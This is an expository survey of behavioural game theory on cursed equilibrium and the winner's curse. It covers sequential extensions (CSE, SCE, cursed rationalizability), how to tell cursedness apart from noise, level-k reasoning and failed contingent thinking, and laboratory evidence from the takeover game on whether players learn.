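# Cursed behaviour in sequential bargaining and dynamic games: the experimental evidence, and whether players learn

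## What other people's moves reveal, and what it means to ignore it

Game theorists call a person "cursed" when she deals with someone who knows more than she does and fails to see that the other person's choices depend on that knowledge. People make this mistake in auctions, haggling, voting and speculative trade, and economists have studied it in the laboratory since the early 1980s.

The usual example is a used-car sale. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) uses a version with a fixed price of $1,000. Half the cars are lemons, worth nothing to anybody, and half are peaches, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which kind he has. A buyer who averages over all the cars expects a value of $1,500 and thinks $1,000 is a bargain. But no owner of a peach will sell it for half of what it is worth to him, so a seller who accepts $1,000 must have a lemon.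 A buyer who ignores this pays $1,000 for a worthless car every time the sale goes through.

The seller's private information is what he knows and the buyer does not, and game theorists call the particular thing he knows his type. Adverse selection is the tendency for the deals that go through to be the worse ones, because the better-informed side chooses. The winner's curse is the loss that follows when someone overlooks that winning an auction, or having an offer accepted, is bad news about value. The name comes from auctions of objects that have the same unknown value for everyone, where the most optimistic bidder tends to win. Eyster and Rabin describe an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to students. Each jar held $8.00. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

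Avoiding the loss takes contingent reasoning, which means working out, before an event happens, what would be true if it did. *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) illustrates the failure to do this with Groucho Marx, who resigned from a club because he did not want to belong to any club that would have him. Marx drew the right conclusion from being accepted, but only after it happened. His application could matter only if the club accepted it, so he could have reasoned the same way before he applied.

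### The three-state trading game

The car buyer has no private information, but Eyster and Rabin also built a trading game in which each side has some. It is small enough to solve by hand. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, restate it with payoffs of 3, 1 and −3. There are three equally likely states. Two players decide simultaneously whether to trade, and they trade only if both accept. Otherwise both get zero.

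| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff from trade | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Player 2's payoff from trade | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| What player 1 knows | "1 or 2" | "1 or 2" | "3" |
| What player 2 knows | "1" | "2 or 3" | "2 or 3" |

Three of the four situations are easy. If player 1 knows the state is 1 or 2, he gains from trade either way and accepts. If he knows it is 3, he declines. If player 2 knows the state is 1, she declines. The harder situation is when player 2 knows only that the state is 2 or 3, each equally likely.

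Trade looks attractive to player 2 if she ignores player 1's choices, because the average of −1 and 3 is +1. But player 1 declines in state 3, so if player 2 accepts, she gets −1 half the time (state 2, where the trade goes through) and 0 half the time (state 3, where it does not). Accepting is worth −0.5 and declining is worth 0, so she should decline. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard benchmark in which every player draws correct inferences and best-responds, these two players never trade.

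Now suppose player 2 is fully cursed. She correctly believes that player 1 accepts half the time when she is in this position, but doesn't realise that his acceptance depends on the state. She therefore sees four equally likely cases: he accepts in state 2 (−1), he accepts in state 3 (+3), he declines in state 2 (0), or he declines in state 3 (0). The average is +0.5, so she accepts. But the trade goes through only in state 2, so she loses 1 each time it does.

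### Cursed equilibrium and χ

Eyster and Rabin turn this into a general definition with one number, χ (chi), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how cursed a player is. The player's belief about what another type does is a blend:

believed chance that type t takes action a = χ × (how often a occurs on average) + (1 − χ) × (how often type t really takes a)

In a cursed equilibrium every player best-responds to beliefs of this form. At χ = 0 it is the same as Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and at χ = 1 players infer nothing from what others do. For every χ in between, players still know how often each action occurs, and they are wrong only about which types of player take it.

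In the trading game, a player 2 with cursedness χ believes that player 1 accepts with probability 1 − χ/2 in state 2 (the true probability is 1) and χ/2 in state 3 (the true probability is 0). Her perceived value of accepting is therefore ½ × (1 − χ/2) × (−1) + ½ × (χ/2) × 3, which simplifies to χ − ½. She accepts when χ is above ½ and is indifferent when χ is exactly ½.

The cut-off of 1/2 is specific to these payoffs. In Eyster and Rabin's original version the payoffs are 1, ε and −1, and trade occurs when ε ≤ χ/(2 − χ). If the loss in state 2 is only a tenth of the gain in state 3, a χ of about 0.18 is enough. The car buyer needs a χ above 2/3. A person with χ = 0.6 would therefore accept in the three-state game above but refuse the car, so from a single decision you can tell only whether someone's χ is above or below the cut-off for that game. Eyster and Rabin propose testing the whole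 idea by checking whether one value of χ per person accounts for what that person does across many games. They did not carry out this demanding test in full, because they estimate different values for different experiments.

Two of their results identify cases where cursedness makes no difference. If a player would learn nothing about her own payoffs from the other players' types, cursed and Bayesian Nash equilibria are the same. And if players' actions don't depend on what they know, a player who ignores the link between knowledge and action makes no mistake, because there is no link. An experimenter can use either case to build a control condition.

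It is less clear what a cursed player is thinking. Read literally, the definition means she falsely believes that player 1 sometimes accepts a trade on which he is sure to lose 3. Eyster and Rabin reject that reading. They say she fails to think through how he uses his information, not that she thinks he is foolish. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, make the same point by treating the error as a mistake about her own payoffs. She averages what trade is worth to her over the states she thinks possible (here, +1), then plays as if that average were her actual payoff. Both the false belief and the averaging mistake lead her to accept. The two explanations differ when the opponent is a machine with a published rule, because she then has nobody to hold a false belief about but can still make the averaging mistake. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa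 in which people bid against computer players that copied the bidder's own past behaviour. The results went against the literal-belief reading.

Cursed equilibrium is awkward for games in which players move in turn, because it predicts that player 2 makes the same mistake whether or not she has watched player 1 accept. Theorists who have extended it to such games disagree about how to fix this.

### Other explanations of the same choice

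A player 2 who accepts in the trading game need not be cursed. Acceptance has several other possible explanations, and most of the difficulty in this literature is telling them apart.

Noise is the simplest alternative explanation. In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often than worse ones, and they make an error less often the more they lose by it. A player 2 who correctly sees that accepting is worth −0.5 will sometimes accept anyway. Against a player 1 who never errs, noise alone should keep her acceptance rate below one half, whereas a sufficiently cursed player accepts more than half the time. Player 1's errors complicate this comparison. If real player 1s accept by mistake in state 3 more than a third as often as they accept in state 2, then accepting is profitable for player 2 and she has made no error. An experimenter therefore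 has to check how the informed side actually behaved before calling the uninformed side naive. Eyster and Rabin see noise as complementing cursedness, and they allow for random error when they fit χ to data.

Level-k models offer a different account. A level-1 player assumes that others choose at random, a level-2 player assumes that others are level 1, and so on. A level-1 player 2 thinks player 1 flips a coin in every state, values accepting at +0.5 and accepts. This is exactly the fully cursed calculation, and no amount of data from this game could separate the two. The match is partly luck, because player 1's true acceptance rate in her situation also happens to be one half. Cohen and Li's 2026 paper has a game in which it is not:

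- The state is good with probability 3/4, and player 1, who sees it, participates only when it is good.
- Player 2 does not see the state. Entering pays her 1 if player 1 participates. If he stays out, it costs her 1 in the good state and 5 in the bad one. Not entering pays 0.

Player 1 is absent only in the bad state, so entering is actually worth −0.5. A fully cursed player 2 knows that he participates three times in four but spreads his absences evenly over both states, so she values entering at +0.25 and enters. A level-1 player, who expects player 1 to decide by coin flip, values entering at −0.5 and stays out. A level-2 player, who correctly expects player 1 to follow the state, also stays out. However, a modeller may choose a different starting guess for level 1, and if that guess has player 1 participating at least two-thirds of the time, level-1 players can enter too.

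Failed contingent reasoning is harder to distinguish from cursedness, because the person may understand that other people act on what they know but fail to see which event her own choice depends on. In the trading game, she would know that player 1 declines in state 3 and still calculate as if saying "accept" were enough to make the trade happen. She would then expect +1, more than the fully cursed player expects. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, found that the curse persisted in a task with no opponent, which fits this account better than one based on beliefs about other players.

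Louis tried to distinguish people who don't see that another player's choice carries information from people who see this but can't reason about the choice before observing it. In his game, a barrel of ten apples is equally likely to be all good or partly bad. A computer draws an apple, puts it back, and accepts the barrel if the apple was good. The participant also draws an apple, but can get the barrel only if the computer refuses it. Since the computer refuses only after drawing a bad apple, any barrel the participant gets is bad, so the participant should always refuse. The prize for getting a good barrel is the same as for avoiding a bad one, so neither choice is safer and caution gives no reason to prefer one. In some rounds, participants could pay 10 points, against a prize of 100, to see the computer's choice before choosing. A cursed person has no reason to pay, since she thinks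 the computer's choice carries no information. Someone who knows it carries information but can't work out what it implies until she sees it does have a reason to pay.

Of the 97 participants, 30 mostly followed their own apple when choosing blind but refused once they had seen the computer refuse. They paid 48 per cent of the time, compared with roughly a third for everyone else. In Louis's best-fitting estimate, about 51 per cent of participants are cursed, 28 per cent are pure cases of failed contingent reasoning, and 21 per cent are rational. I would treat those shares as rough.

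Even participants with no reason to pay did so about a third of the time. Louis also wrote his formal model of the contingent-reasoning failure after seeing the results. Still, the group that paid more did so mainly when one more draw from the barrel would have been most informative, a pattern that a cursed person would have no reason to follow.

The last possible explanation is taste, since some people like risk and some would rather do something than sit out round after round. A liking for risk cannot explain acceptance in the trading game if player 2 understands the game, because she can only lose 1 or nothing. It can explain acceptance in games where a bad offer sometimes brings a gain. Enjoyment of playing is harder to dismiss, since in the trading game it only has to be worth half a point a round. A second version of the game with similar stakes but no hidden information would test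 this explanation, because playing would be just as enjoyable but cursed reasoning could not affect the choice.

Eyster and Rabin also consider overconfidence, where traders overrate their own information relative to other people's. This can produce the same excess trade when both sides have information, but it cannot explain the car buyer, who has none to overrate.

Noise and failed contingent reasoning are strategic errors, meaning failures to best-respond that don't come from a wrong belief about other people. A level-1 player has a wrong belief, but a different one from the cursed player's. Someone who plays for fun makes no error.

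### Three things "learning" can mean

Whether people get over the curse depends a good deal on what counts as getting over it. Suppose player 2 accepts in the trading game, loses 1 several times and stops accepting. She has adjusted her behaviour, but she could have done so without knowing why she lost. She understands the game if she sees that player 1 accepts only when the state is bad for player 2. She transfers the lesson if she uses it elsewhere, for instance when the seller of a used car says yes too quickly. Falling losses over twenty rounds of one game are evidence of adjustment, but they don't show whether players understand why they lost or would transfer the lesson.

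People often fail to apply what they have learned in one setting to another. Cohen and Li (2026) cite a 1989 study by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, who brought construction managers with real bidding experience into a laboratory auction. The managers fell for the winner's curse and did no better than students. Cohen and Li guess that the managers had rules of thumb that worked for building contracts and did not think to apply them in a new setting.

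Feedback may even hinder learning. Rick and Weber (2010), in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, distinguish shallow learning, which is tied to one setting, from deeper learning that carries over to others. In three experiments, they found that people who played without feedback could learn iterated dominance, the step-by-step elimination of bad moves that also solves the trading game, and that these players applied it to new games with a similar structure. Players who had received feedback typically did not. Asking people to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding feedback, which suggests that both make people think harder. The experiments tested iterated dominance, not inference from private information, so it is unclear how far the result extends to the curse. Louis's participants, who also played without feedback,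 moved slightly towards the right choice over 40 rounds.

Whether players learn also depends on what feedback they see. Eyster and Rabin sketch conditions under which full cursedness could last: newcomers know the odds of each state, they see how often earlier players took each action but not what those players earned, and they don't think about other people's motives. In the trading game, such a newcomer in the "2 or 3" position would see player 1 accept about half the time, as she expected, and would never have reason to change her beliefs. If she sees her own payoffs, she finds that she loses 1 on every completed trade and never gets the 3 she expected. Cohen and Li raise this as an objection to cursed equilibrium, asking why players experienced enough to know how often others accept would not also notice that they keep losing money. A player who always declines, however, earns zero every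 round, so her payoffs give her no evidence about whether declining was right.

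## Two theories of the mistake in games played in stages

In the three-state trading game, both players decide at once. Cohen and Li change only the timing. Player 1 moves first, and the game ends if he declines. If he accepts, player 2 sees this and then decides.

The harder case is still the one where player 2 knows only that the state is 2 or 3, but it is now easier. Player 1 never accepts in state 3, so once she sees him accept, she can conclude that the state is 2. She would lose 1 by trading in that state, so she should decline.

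Cursed equilibrium predicts that player 2 still accepts, as she did when both players moved at the same time. Eyster and Rabin's definition treats a game as if everyone picks a complete plan in advance. The plan "accept if I know the state is 2 or 3" leads to the same payoffs whether player 2 commits to it beforehand or carries it out after seeing player 1's move, so the two versions have the same cursed equilibrium.

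Eyster and Rabin thought this implausible. They wrote that "observing actions seems likely to induce more strategic sophistication", and they expected people to be less cursed when they move in turn. They also pointed out a related problem. Suppose a third person, who doesn't care about the outcome, picks the state at random, and players 1 and 2 learn exactly what they learned before. Cursed equilibrium now predicts no trade, although nothing that matters has changed. Cursed players make mistakes only about types, and player 1's information no longer counts as his type because it is about something another player did.

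### Learning too little from what one sees

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, keep Eyster and Rabin's idea of the mistake and apply it again at every stage. Their theory (CSE) covers games in which everyone sees, at the end of each stage, what everyone else did. At each stage a player underestimates how far the others' actions depend on their types, with the same weight χ as before. She then uses Bayes' rule to update, but she feeds this wrong belief into it. The result simplifies to:

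new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × correct Bayesian belief

The "correct Bayesian belief" is the one a player would reach by applying Bayes' rule to her previous belief, which may already be wrong. At χ = 0 she adopts this belief, and at χ = 1 she never changes her mind about the others' types, whatever they do.

In the sequential trading game, player 2 at first believes that states 2 and 3 are equally likely. Once she sees player 1 accept, the correct probability of state 3 is zero, so her new belief in state 3 is χ × ½ + (1 − χ) × 0, or χ/2. She values accepting at (1 − χ/2) × (−1) + (χ/2) × 3, or 2χ − 1. She accepts when χ is above ½ and is indifferent at exactly ½, so CSE allows trade whenever χ is at least ½.

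This is the same cut-off as in the simultaneous game, where she valued accepting at χ − ½. That value has doubled only because she no longer counts the half of cases in which player 1 declines. Seeing him accept does not lead her to infer more than she did in the simultaneous game.

CSE players do learn if they keep receiving evidence. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2026), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a game in which a broadcaster announces a state that only he sees. The state is good or bad with equal probability. He earns 1 for each true announcement and 0 for each false one, so he always tells the truth. He announces the state before a first mover chooses In or Out, and again before a second mover makes the same choice. Out yields 0. In yields α, between 0 and 1, if the state is good, and −1 if it is bad.

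A rational listener who hears "good" is certain at once that the state is good. A CSE listener believes this with probability 1 − 0.5χ, and she stays out if χ is greater than 2α/(1 + α). A second identical announcement lowers the probability she gives to the bad state from 0.5χ to 0.5χ². If α = 0.5 and χ = 0.7, a listener is 65 per cent sure after one announcement that the state is good. This is slightly too low for her to go in, so the first mover stays out. After two announcements she is about 75 per cent sure, so the second mover goes in. The first mover also thinks there is only a 65 per cent chance that the broadcaster will repeat himself.

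### Learning from what happened, but not from what might happen

In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE), by contrast, players draw correct conclusions from what they have seen but make mistakes about what they have not seen, such as a move that someone is making at the same moment or may make later.

SCE formalises the mistake using coarse strategies. The situations in which a player might have to move are grouped together if they offer him the same actions, as far as this is possible without implying that he forgets something. A player using a coarse strategy behaves the same way throughout each group. In the trading game, player 1 can accept or decline whether he knows "1 or 2" or "3", so those two situations form one group. An SCE player responds as if everyone else used coarse strategies, so player 2 supposes that player 1 accepts equally often whatever he knows. But she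 gets the overall frequency right, given what she has observed so far, and revises it whenever she observes something new.

In the simultaneous game player 2 has only her own information, so a fully cursed player makes the same calculation as in cursed equilibrium and accepts. The two theories always agree when two players move simultaneously. In the sequential game she has seen player 1 accept. Whenever he accepts and she knows the state is 2 or 3, it is 2, so she believes it is 2. Accepting is worth −1 to her, so she declines.

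SCE also has a partial version, but the degree of cursedness makes no difference in this game, because she has already seen everything that matters. It makes no difference in the broadcaster game either, where both movers go in after a single "good" and the second announcement adds nothing.

Cohen and Li use an example with Groucho Marx to show that such a player can make a plan and then abandon it. With probability 2/3 the club suits Marx, and staying a member is worth 2. Otherwise it is worth −2. The club knows whether it suits him and wants him only if it doesn't. He can apply, and if admitted he can resign at a cost of 1. An SCE Marx correctly expects the club to admit him one time in three but thinks its decision is unrelated to whether it suits him. Membership then looks worth 2/3 on average, so he applies. When the club admits him, he realises that it must not suit him, and he resigns.

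With the same payoffs, CSE instead predicts that Marx applies only if χ is at least 3/4. A player that cursed learns so little from being admitted that he stays and loses 2.

The idea of lumping situations together goes back to Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium of 2005. In that theory, players sort other people's decision points into classes and expect the average behaviour of the class at every point in it. Fully cursed equilibrium corresponds to one way of sorting. Unlike players in SCE, Jehiel's players work out the average before the game starts and don't revise it. With Cohen and Li's grouping, player 2 believes that player 1 accepts two times in three in every state, so she learns nothing from seeing him accept, and she trades.

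| | Both move at once | Player 2 sees player 1 accept | A third player picks the state; 1 and 2 move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | No trade | No trade | No trade |
| Cursed equilibrium (full) | Trade | Trade | No trade |
| CSE with χ of at least ½ | Trade | Trade | Not defined |
| SCE (full) | Trade | No trade | Trade |
| Analogy-based expectations | Trade | Trade | Trade |
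| Level-1 player | Trade | Trade | Trade |

CSE has no prediction for the last column because it requires everyone to see every move, and the third player's move is partly hidden.

### What an experiment would have to show

One way to test the two theories is to have the same people play both versions of the trading game. Someone who accepts when both players move at once but declines after seeing player 1 accept behaves as SCE predicts. Someone who accepts in both versions fits CSE with a χ of at least ½. But that person also fits the level-1 model, because someone who thinks player 1 is flipping a coin learns nothing from seeing him accept.

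Cohen and Li point to experiments on voting and on asset trading in which people did much better after seeing the relevant event than when they had to imagine it. This counts against CSE as the whole explanation. But a minority still ignored what they had seen, and full SCE cannot explain their behaviour.

Random error alone can also produce a drop in acceptance, which makes the drop weaker evidence for SCE. In the simultaneous game, player 2 loses half a point on average by accepting, because half the time there is no trade. In the sequential game she decides only after player 1 has accepted, so she loses a full point by accepting. People who make random errors, but make fewer when the loss is larger, will therefore accept less often in the sequential game. An experimenter could deal with this by halving the payoffs in the sequential game.

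Failed contingent reasoning is harder to rule out. When player 2 sees player 1 accept, they don't have to imagine it, so anyone who struggles with imagined events will do better, including people who understand how player 1 behaves. SCE predicts the same pattern but describes the mistake as one about other players' strategies. Comparing the timings can show that seeing an event helps, but not that the people who needed to see it had a wrong belief about their opponent.

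The most distinctive evidence for CSE would be a broadcaster experiment in which listeners became more confident each time they heard the same announcement. Here too there are other explanations. A human broadcaster sometimes presses the wrong button, and a rational listener who allows for independent mistakes should also gain confidence from a repeat, so the experimenter would have to check how often the broadcasters were wrong. Using a computer that everyone knows to be truthful would rule out such mistakes, but there would then be no person whose reasons for speaking the listener is supposed to overlook. Some listeners may also be slow to revise their beliefs about anything. Showing them equally informative draws from an urn would test whether they learn more slowly from people than from the draws.

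Fong and colleagues also solve a game of threats in which both theories predict a mistake, but not the same one:

- Player 1 is strong or weak with equal probability, and only he knows which. He either leaves things alone, which gives both players 0, or makes a threat.
- If he threatens, player 2 can concede, which costs her 1 and gives him 1, or escalate.
- If she escalates, he can back down, which costs him 1 and gives her 1, or attack. War with a strong player 1 gives him 2 and costs her 2, and war with a weak one does the reverse.

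Strong players always threaten and then attack, and weak players back down if player 2 escalates. In the standard equilibrium, weak players bluff half the time and player 2 escalates half the time.

A fully cursed CSE player 2 learns nothing from the threat. She also thinks that strong and weak players are equally likely to attack, so she values escalating at +0.5 and conceding at −1, and always escalates. Weak players then stop bluffing, so every threat comes from a strong player, and she loses 2 in the war that follows. The same happens for any χ above about 0.45.

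An SCE player 2 judges correctly how likely it is that the person threatening her is strong, but she wrongly expects strong and weak players to go on to attack equally often. This makes escalating look better than it is, so weak players bluff less, only about 19 per cent of the time when she is fully cursed. She still escalates half the time at every degree of cursedness. An experimenter could therefore test whether people in her position escalate nearly always or only about half the time, though subjects would need many rounds to settle into behaviour this finely balanced.

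The theories also disagree about games in which nobody has private information. In one such game, player 1 chooses B or R, and player 2 sees the choice and answers b or r. Each player gets 2 if they play B and b, 1 if they play R and r, and 0 if they play B and r. Player 2 does best to match, so player 1 should choose B. CSE predicts that he does, because there are no types to be wrong about. SCE allows him to choose R if he is at least half cursed, because he thinks player 2 would answer r whatever he did. Frequent choices of R would be evidence for SCE that doesn't depend on hidden information.

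This last prediction depends on the names of the options. If player 2's choices after B have different names from her choices after R, the theory no longer groups the two situations together and no longer predicts the mistake. Real people might well make the same mistake under either set of names. Cohen and Li accept the criticism and offer a variant, causal SCE, in which players understand that their own moves affect what others do.

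Cursed equilibrium faces a similar objection. If player 1's options in the simultaneous trading game are renamed "accept only if I know it is 1 or 2" and "accept only if I know it is 3", both types of player 1 choose the option with the first name. Player 2 then has no link between type and action to neglect, and cursed equilibrium predicts no trade. CSE must share this problem, since it makes the same predictions as cursed equilibrium when everyone moves at once.

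CSE also affects the choice of control condition. Under cursed equilibrium, a game is a safe control if other players' types tell a player nothing about her own payoffs. The working-paper version of *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) showed that this is no longer true when the game has several stages, because types still help to predict what people will do later. For example, if another player may be generous by nature and keeps passing up money, his choices help you predict what he will do next, but a CSE player learns from them too slowly.

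### Can an experienced player stay cursed?

Like cursed equilibrium, CSE and SCE are equilibrium theories. They assume that players have correct beliefs about one another's behaviour, except for the specific mistake that each theory describes. Cohen and Li object to cursed equilibrium on the grounds that anyone experienced enough to hold such beliefs should also have noticed the losses, and this objection applies to all three theories. In the sequential trading game, a CSE player 2 with a χ of 0.8 expects to gain 0.6 each time she accepts, but she loses 1 every time.

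Eyster and Rabin's defence, that newcomers may see what earlier players did but not what they earned, applies only to full cursedness. They did not model it formally, and they doubted that a similar argument would justify values of χ between 0 and 1. They also noted that the defence is stronger when players' information is independent. When information is correlated, a bidder has to learn separately how her rivals bid when her own estimate is high and when it is low, which takes far more observations. They justified the model mainly by how well it fits data, though some of their own data suggested that players become less cursed with experience.

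The economist Drew Fudenberg objected in 2006 that, since cursedness usually declines with experience, "the curse, while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon", a remark that Cohen and Li quote. An equilibrium is meant to describe where behaviour settles. If the mistake shrinks as people learn, the early rounds of an experiment show behaviour that has not yet settled.

How much this matters depends on how long learning takes. Cohen and Li read the auction experiments as showing that the winner's curse survives high stakes and moderate experience and fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice. They add that many of the deals where the curse does most damage happen once, such as the sale of a firm, a government auction of an offshore tract, or a decision whether to settle a lawsuit. In such cases it hardly matters where behaviour would end up after a hundred rounds. But the people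 involved also can't know how often others take each action, and cursed equilibrium assumes they do.

Cohen and Li keep the mistake without assuming equilibrium, and call the result cursed rationalizability. They start with every action available to every type of player and delete any that is not a cursed response to some belief about the others. A cursed response is the best choice for someone who treats the others' actions as unrelated to the state. They then repeat the deletion, allowing only beliefs in which each type of opponent uses its remaining actions, until no more actions can be deleted. In games where a player can veto the deal, they also require beliefs in the first round of deletion to give every action some chance. Otherwise a player could justify almost any action by being certain that the other side will refuse.

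In the simultaneous trading game this takes one round. Player 2, who knows only that the state is 2 or 3, thinks that trade is worth +1 on average. She therefore wants to accept as long as she gives player 1 any chance of accepting, even if she doesn't know that he accepts half the time. A rational player 2 takes two rounds to reach her choice, first seeing that player 1 will decline in state 3 and then declining herself. The usual prediction of trade therefore doesn't require players to have learned anything about each other's behaviour.

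A theory that drops the equilibrium assumption sometimes allows behaviour that cursed equilibrium rules out. In a game from Cohen and Li, an informed player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and an uninformed player does not. Each can call heads, call tails, or stay out and collect 1 for certain. The informed player should never call falsely. If he calls truthfully, he wins 4 when the other player makes the same call and loses 4 when she makes the opposite one. The uninformed player can gain by calling only if he calls falsely, so she should stay out.

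A cursed player in her position may call anyway. Suppose she thinks he calls tails when the coin shows tails and stays out when it shows heads. She ignores the link between his call and the coin and values calling heads at 2, although it is really worth nothing. The informed player will call if he expects her to match him. For betting to happen on both sides of the coin, he has to expect her to call heads when he has seen heads and tails when he has seen tails, which she can't do because she hasn't seen the coin. Cursed equilibrium requires him to hold the same correct belief about her in both cases, and it predicts that everyone stays out. Cursed rationalizability allows the betting when χ is at least ½. Such bets seem more plausible the first time two strangers play than the fiftieth.

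Like cursed rationalizability, level-k models do not assume equilibrium, but Cohen and Li show that they place the error differently. A level-k player starts from a mistaken guess and reasons correctly from there, whereas a cursed player makes the error at every step. In Cohen and Li's entry game, a level-k player 2 therefore stays out at level 2 and above, whatever the starting guess, while a cursed player 2 enters however many steps of reasoning she takes.

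In two-player games, though, a modeller who can choose any starting guess for each level-1 player can reproduce every prediction of cursed rationalizability, as long as all types of opponent behave alike under that guess. To separate the theories, an experimenter needs evidence that a particular person reasons at least two steps ahead and still makes the mistake. One way to get this evidence could be to ask player 2 what she thinks player 1 does in each state. If she answers correctly and then enters, the starting guess does not explain her mistake.

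Cohen and Li acknowledge that the laboratory games they re-examine can't distinguish cursed rationalizability from cursed equilibrium, and that their new theory doesn't capture the difference between seeing an event and imagining it. This makes it hard to choose a theory for the first few rounds of a game played in stages. CSE and SCE account for the order of moves but assume knowledge that players have had no chance to acquire by then. Cursed rationalizability drops that assumption, but its predictions don't depend on whether player 2 saw player 1 accept.

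## The takeover game: making repeated offers to a better-informed seller

The used-car buyer can only accept or refuse a fixed price. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, who also ran the coin-jar auctions, designed a game in which the buyer names the price. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reprints the instructions from their 1985 paper. One company wants to buy another, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its current managers, the target is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share. It is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer, who would run it better. She makes a single offer without knowing the value. The seller knows it and accepts any offer at least as high as what the company is worth to him.

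Every sale creates value, so buying looks attractive. But suppose the buyer offers $60. The seller accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to him. Such companies are worth $30 to him on average and $45 to her, so she loses $15 on a typical purchase. Since he accepts 60 per cent of the time, the offer costs her $9 on average. For any offer b up to 100, the same calculation gives

average profit = (b/100) × (¾b − b) = −b²/400

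Every positive offer loses money, and the best offer is zero.

A fully cursed buyer knows that the seller accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, but she thinks the companies she gets are worth $75 to her on average, whatever she offers. She therefore offers $37.50, which maximises (b/100) × (75 − b).

| Offer | Chance that the seller accepts | Average worth to the buyer of the companies she gets | True average profit | Profit a fully cursed buyer expects |
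|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 15 | −1.0 | +11.0 |
| 37.5 | 37.5% | 28.1 | −3.5 | +14.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5 | −6.3 | +12.5 |
| 60 | 60% | 45 | −9.0 | +9.0 |
| 75 | 75% | 56.3 | −14.1 | 0 |

### Offers too high even for a cursed buyer

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. According to Thaler, more than 90 per cent of each group made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Offers were only slightly lower when money was at stake.

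So the usual offer was well above 37.5, the highest that cursed equilibrium allows. A partly cursed buyer's best offer is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), which is 30 when χ is ½ and 37.5 when χ is 1, so no degree of cursedness leads to an offer of 50. Cursedness can explain why people offer anything at all, but it can't fully explain why they offer so much.

Thaler's account of how a typical subject thinks suggests a second mistake besides cursedness. The subject reasons that the company is worth $50 to the seller on average and $75 to the buyer, so an offer in between should leave both better off. This replaces a range of possible companies with a single average one. If every company were worth exactly $50 to its owner, an offer of $51 would always succeed and an offer of $40 never would. Someone who thinks like this overlooks that an acceptance is bad news about the company's value, as a cursed buyer does,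 but she also overlooks that a low offer often succeeds. A fully cursed buyer weighs the chance of acceptance against the price, which is why she offers only $37.50.

Enjoyment of doing deals could in principle make up the difference, but a fully cursed buyer who offers $60 would have to value the pleasure of completing a purchase at $45.

Level-k models don't predict offers of 50 either, at least with the usual assumptions about level-0 play. A level-1 buyer who thinks the seller flips a coin to decide whether to accept, whatever the price, should offer zero. That is the optimal offer, though her reasoning is wrong. If she instead thinks the seller picks a minimum price at random between 0 and 100, she makes the same calculation as a fully cursed buyer and offers 37.5.

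### Buyers who offer too little

Since the best offer in the original game is zero, any mistake at all shows up as offering too much. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman got round this in 1994 by changing the range of values. If the company is worth between X and X + R to the seller, the best offer in their designs is 2X, while Cohen and Li show that a fully cursed buyer offers 1.25X + 0.375R. Raising X and R therefore moves the two offers by different amounts, and a suitable choice can put the cursed offer above the best one, below it or exactly on it. Holt and Sherman ran one version of each kind:

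| Value to the seller | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | What buyers offered on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | More than $3.56 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | About $2.00 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | Less than $0.81 |

In the version with the lowest values, an offer of $1.00 buys every company. The average company is worth $1.125 to the buyer, so she makes 12.5 cents on average. If she offers less, she saves money on each purchase but loses the most valuable companies. A cursed buyer thinks the companies she loses are only average, so she offers 81 cents. She then buys about five companies in eight and makes an average of 10.7 cents a round. Holt and Sherman called this the loser's curse. They chose the numbers so that the best offer earns 12.5 cents in all three versions, and the cursed offer earns 10.7 cents in both versions where it is a mistake.

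These results rule out a simple taste for overbidding. People who like winning, gambling or closing deals should offer too much in all three versions, but Holt and Sherman's buyers did so in only one. Fear of losing money cannot explain the results either, because it should lower offers in all three.

Random error is a slightly better explanation. In the lowest-value version, an offer slightly under $1.00 costs almost nothing, but every cent over $1.00 is wasted. Buyers who understand the game but make careless mistakes would therefore err on the low side more often, and their average offer would be below $1.00. But in the highest-value version, offers 50 cents above and below $3.00 earn the same, so careless buyers have no reason to average more than $3.56.

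The remaining explanation is that buyers failed to connect acceptance with value. But their offers went past the fully cursed prediction in both directions, so something else was adding to the mistake, as in Samuelson and Bazerman's data. The results also do not show that buyers misjudged another person, because Holt and Sherman's seller was a computer that followed a rule the buyers knew.

### Twenty rounds, then a hundred

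Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll tested in 1987 whether people learn to avoid the curse with practice, as economists often argue they will. They had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University each play 20 rounds for money. After every round, the students learned what the company had been worth, whether the seller had accepted and how much they had made or lost. Thaler reports that five of the 69 learned to offer a dollar or less, starting in round 8 on average. The other 64 showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose over the last few rounds. *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1991), the published work that followed, also found that repeated feedback did not eliminate the curse.

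Twenty rounds may be too few for players to learn. In *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*, Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001) gave 54 students in Bonn 100 rounds each. The highest possible value was always 99, but the lowest was 1, 11 or 21, depending on the version. In the versions starting at 11 and 21, the best offer was well above zero. The students bid against a machine and learned the value after every round, whether or not they had bought. Each also received 20 points a round so that losses would not bankrupt them.

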